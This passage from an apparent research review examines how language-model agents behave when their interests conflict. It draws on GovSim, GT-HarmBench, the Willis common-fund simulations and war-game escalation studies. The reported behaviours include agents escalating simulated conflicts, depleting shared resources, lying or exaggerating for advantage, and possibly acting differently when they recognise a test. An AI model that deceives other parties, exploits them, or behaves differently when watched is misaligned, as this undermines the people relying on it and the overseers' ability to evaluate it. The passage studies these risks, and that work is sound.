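These problems can arise where the stakes are very high. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models escalated conflicts in some form, even when peaceful options were available. The experiment had no comparison group of nations with a common objective, so it doesn't show how much of the escalation came from conflicting interests.

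### How selfish behaviour can spread

Selfish behaviour can become common even if agents don't start out selfish. In the common-fund game, an agent that keeps its unit always ends up with one more unit than a contributor in the same group. If users copy whichever agents earn the most, selfish agents can spread even as the average payoff falls.

Willis and colleagues simulated this process with 512 users. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or collective. The models had already written strategies in words and turned them into short programs, which played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. After each set of games, every user compared results with a randomly chosen user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The researchers ran the simulation 100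 times, for 2,000 generations each.

The experiments used the common-fund game and two others. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the shared-resource game, agents who take too much leave less to regrow. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0% at the lowest total payoff a group could get to 100% at the highest.

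| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The 23% for large groups in the collective-risk game is about what they would score if nobody ever contributed (24%). Groups get the lowest possible score when 31 of the 64 agents contribute and just miss the threshold.

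Small groups do better partly because some of them consist only of collective users. These groups can earn more than selfish groups, so other users copy them. The same should happen between teams with a common payoff, where users can copy the more successful teams. Copying can't favour a team's selfish members, because everyone on the team earns the same.

Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. The agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate. The users cared only about payoffs and could switch models without penalty. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, although larger groups remained at greater risk of a poor outcome.

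### GovSim

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models could manage a shared resource. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. The other two scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river, use the same arithmetic.

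The agents can each catch 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. Suppose one agent takes 20 in the first month and the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, and the group can restore the lake to 100 if everyone takes only 6 the next month. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, and the others catch 16 each. The greedy agent gains 6 tons while the group loses 10, so an agent that cared only about the total catch wouldn't take the extra fish.

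Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each scenario. A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded most often, in 53.3% of runs (8 of 15), followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the other models used up the resource within the first two months. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

These results are weaker evidence about conflicting interests than they may seem, because Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. A team with a joint objective would also empty the lake if its members couldn't foresee those effects. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to rerun the same models with the group's total catch as every agent's goal.

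In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues told a newcomer to maximise its own profit and added it to a group of four GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three runs out of 15, which could easily be chance. The group's efficiency fell from 55.0% to 31.3%, and the catch was divided much less equally. But the newcomer also knew nothing about the group's earlier discussions, so selfishness may not explain the whole effect.

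All these models are old by 2026 standards. A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results and extended them to newer kinds of model. More recent studies change the simulation itself. All GovSim agents have the same role and the same right to fish, so *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) adds an agent with the right to seize whatever is left. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) calculates what a single planner could sustain and what non-cooperative users would take, which helps distinguish a poor decision from an impossible task.

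In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents can write their own fishing rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine agents for catching too much, transfer fish between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down, so a lack of foresight can't fully explain the outcome. Selfishness may not fully explain it either, because some of the rejected rules would have removed members and the agents expressed ethical concerns throughout.

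### When agents can believe each other

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it doesn't itself change the sender's payoff, nobody can check it, and it doesn't bind the sender. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much information such messages can carry when the sender and receiver want different things.

For example, suppose an agent needs some share of a server's time. Every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and only the agent knows the true figure. A second agent, the allocator, wants to grant exactly what the first agent needs, but the first agent wants 10 percentage points more. If the allocator believed every request, an agent that needed 40% would ask for 50%. If the allocator subtracted 10 points from every request, the agent would ask for 60%.

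The agents can still communicate, but only roughly. In the most informative equilibrium, the first agent says "low" if it needs less than 30% and "high" otherwise. The allocator responds with the middle of the range, 15% or 65%. If the first agent needs exactly 30%, it would like 40%, which is equally far from both. It prefers 15% if it needs less and 65% if it needs more, so it never gains by sending the wrong message.

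If the first agent wanted at least 25 points more than it needed, its messages would carry no information. If it wanted only what it needed, as when teammates have identical payoffs, it could report the exact figure and the allocator could believe it.

Defences that work in a team may therefore fail between agents with different owners. A fact-checker such as STAR, from the quiz experiments, can identify a few liars when the rest of the team has no reason to lie. But when agents with different owners schedule a meeting, each may exaggerate how much its user dislikes Fridays. No fact-checker can test that claim, and excluding every agent that exaggerates might exclude them all.

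Researchers also can't test every remedy on a fully cooperative team. If one team member pays a fine to another, their common payoff stays the same, so the fine can't deter anyone who cares only about that payoff. An experiment on such a team would show no effect, even if the fine would work between selfish agents.

Other results should carry over well. Terrarium's context attack, which overloads agents with text, would presumably work just as well on agents that serve different people. The third premise applies to results that depend on why agents speak or act as they do, but much less to software weaknesses that an outsider can exploit.

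### GT-HarmBench

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 models play games with and without conflicting interests. They started with 1,612 entries in a database of AI risks, of which 604 involved strategic interaction. GPT-5.1 turned these into scenarios based on six types of game, each with two players and two actions, and checked the results. The final benchmark contains 1,535 scenarios. In one, two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development.

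The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game work as described earlier. In battle of the sexes, two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different concerts. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both do worst if they crash. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they join a risky project together, but a player who joins alone does worse than one who stays out.

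Each model played against a copy of itself, without communicating. The table shows how often the pair reached an outcome with the highest total payoff, averaged over the 15 models. The last column shows how often two players would do so if each chose by tossing a coin. In chicken, this rate depends on the scenario, because several outcomes can tie for the highest total.

| Game | Scenarios | Best total reached | Coin tosses |
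|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 25% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 25–75% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 25% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 50% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 25% |

The overall figure is 61%. The differences between games don't simply follow the amount of conflict. Models did worse in the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome, than in chicken, where they don't. In battle of the sexes, they did slightly worse than chance.

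The results for individual models are better evidence that success in a team doesn't carry over to games where players' interests conflict. Grok 4.1 Fast reached the best total in 88% of coordination games but only 2% of prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-4o did so in 66% and 79%, respectively. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.04, so a model's coordination score was almost no help in predicting its score in the dilemma. However, 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and several of them come from the same developer.

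Cobben and colleagues also tested five remedies on six of the models by adding a description of each remedy to the prompt. Describing a trusted mediator, who privately recommends an action to each player, raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. Describing contracts raised it by only 3 points.

In chicken, two of the remedies increased crashes, from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts, because models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight. Two drivers choosing a side of the road would have no such temptation, since each does best by matching the other. However, the models only read descriptions of the remedies and didn't exchange real messages or negotiate contracts, so the figures may partly reflect how readily a model follows a suggestion in its prompt.

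### Can toy dilemmas tell us about advanced agents?

Tilli accepts that mixed-motive interactions could be dangerous but doubts that experiments like these can show how advanced agents will behave. Games such as the prisoner's dilemma are much simpler than real situations, and so well known that models have probably read about them in training. Current models change their behaviour when a researcher rewords the scenario, and may behave differently if they realise they are being tested.

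Tilli also points out that these models are not very strategic. A model may cooperate because it fails to detect that defecting would be advantageous. A developer could mistake this cooperation for evidence of safety, even though a more capable successor might detect the advantage.

GT-HarmBench provides considerable support for this criticism. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios, the share of best outcomes fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and left only the payoffs, models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. Shuffling the options lowered scores in the coordination games by 10.5 points, because models had tended to pick the first option.

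Cobben and colleagues looked for signs that models knew they were being tested. Another model read the written reasoning of ten of the models and found such awareness in only 0.34% of the samples. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

We therefore shouldn't treat a cooperation rate from one of these games as a prediction. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, but we can infer little from that about how a later model would negotiate a real contract. Studying only teams wouldn't avoid this problem, because scheduling meetings for invented users is also a simplified task, and models can be sensitive to its wording or recognise it as a test.

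Tilli's alternative is to study particular properties of agents, such as whether they keep promises, make threats or let others exploit them. Researchers would measure each property in many tasks, and separately investigate how it affects groups of agents. In an example of the second kind of work, Piatti and colleagues found that GovSim agents preserved the resource significantly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

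This approach would make the results less dependent on one famous game, but testing many of the properties on Tilli's list would still require conflicting interests. One is whether an agent keeps its commitments even to its own disadvantage, which a researcher can observe only if the agent would benefit from breaking them. Tilli would also keep simulations to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

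### Could developers make agents altruistic?

Developers might also remove the conflict by building altruistic agents. If every agent gave the same weight to each person's interests, none of the failures above would arise. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, so it might take only a few developers to make most agents altruistic.

Similar agents might cooperate without being altruistic. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory in which an agent in a prisoner's dilemma reasons that a near-copy of itself will probably make the same choice. Cooperating then looks better than defecting, because the two agents will probably either both cooperate or both defect. In GT-HarmBench's main results, every pair consisted of two copies of the same model, yet they cooperated in only 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Cobben and colleagues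 found that when different models played each other, scores across all the games were 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models' scores fell the most.

Selfish agents can also exploit altruistic ones. In the common-fund game, a lone contributor among three free-riders gets 0.5 while they get 1.5 each. Its owner could double that payoff by switching to a selfish agent. Hammond and colleagues think a remedy that requires changing every agent's objectives is unlikely to work when self-interested companies develop the agents independently.

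Agents with good intentions may do badly even when they interact only with each other. In Willis and colleagues' experiments, groups of 64 Gemini strategies, all written with a collective attitude, achieved only about half of the possible welfare in the shared-resource game. In the collective-risk game, groups with many collective strategies lost welfare because more agents contributed than the threshold required. An agent that wants to help everyone also has to learn what each person wants, and people have a reason to exaggerate their preferences, as in the multi-principal assistance games described earlier.

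Altruistic training could still reduce conflict a great deal, particularly where one company controls all the agents on a platform. But a developer would need mixed-motive tests to tell whether the training had worked, since an altruistic agent and a selfish one behave identically when all agents share the same payoff.

### What a planted aim can't show

A researcher could also keep the joint objective but give some team members a hidden aim of their own, as in *COLOSSEUM*. This makes the game mixed-motive and restores much of what an ordinary team experiment leaves out, while keeping a joint score.

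Instructing some agents to be disloyal is a good way to measure how much damage they could do, but it can't show how often agents would become disloyal without the instruction, because the researcher decides how many agents are disloyal. Willis and colleagues also gave their agents selfish or collective attitudes, but users then copied whoever earned more, and this determined the share of selfish agents in the final population. They found that this share changed with group size, which they could not have discovered if they had fixed the share in advance.

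An agent that is told to lie may also respond to a remedy differently from one that lies to gain points. Suppose a lie gains an agent 3 points and a new rule fines liars 5. An agent that lies to gain points will stop, but one whose prompt tells it to lie may continue, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the fine doesn't work. The researcher can also overestimate a remedy. If the prompt mentions one specific lie, a filter that blocks it may look effective, whereas an agent trying to gain points would look for another lie that gained as many.

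The agents outside the coalition in *COLOSSEUM* are also unrealistically loyal to the joint objective, so they don't make threats or demand a better share before they agree to help. When every agent has its own principal, all of them may bargain this way, and two honest agents with no hidden aims can still fail to reach a deal.
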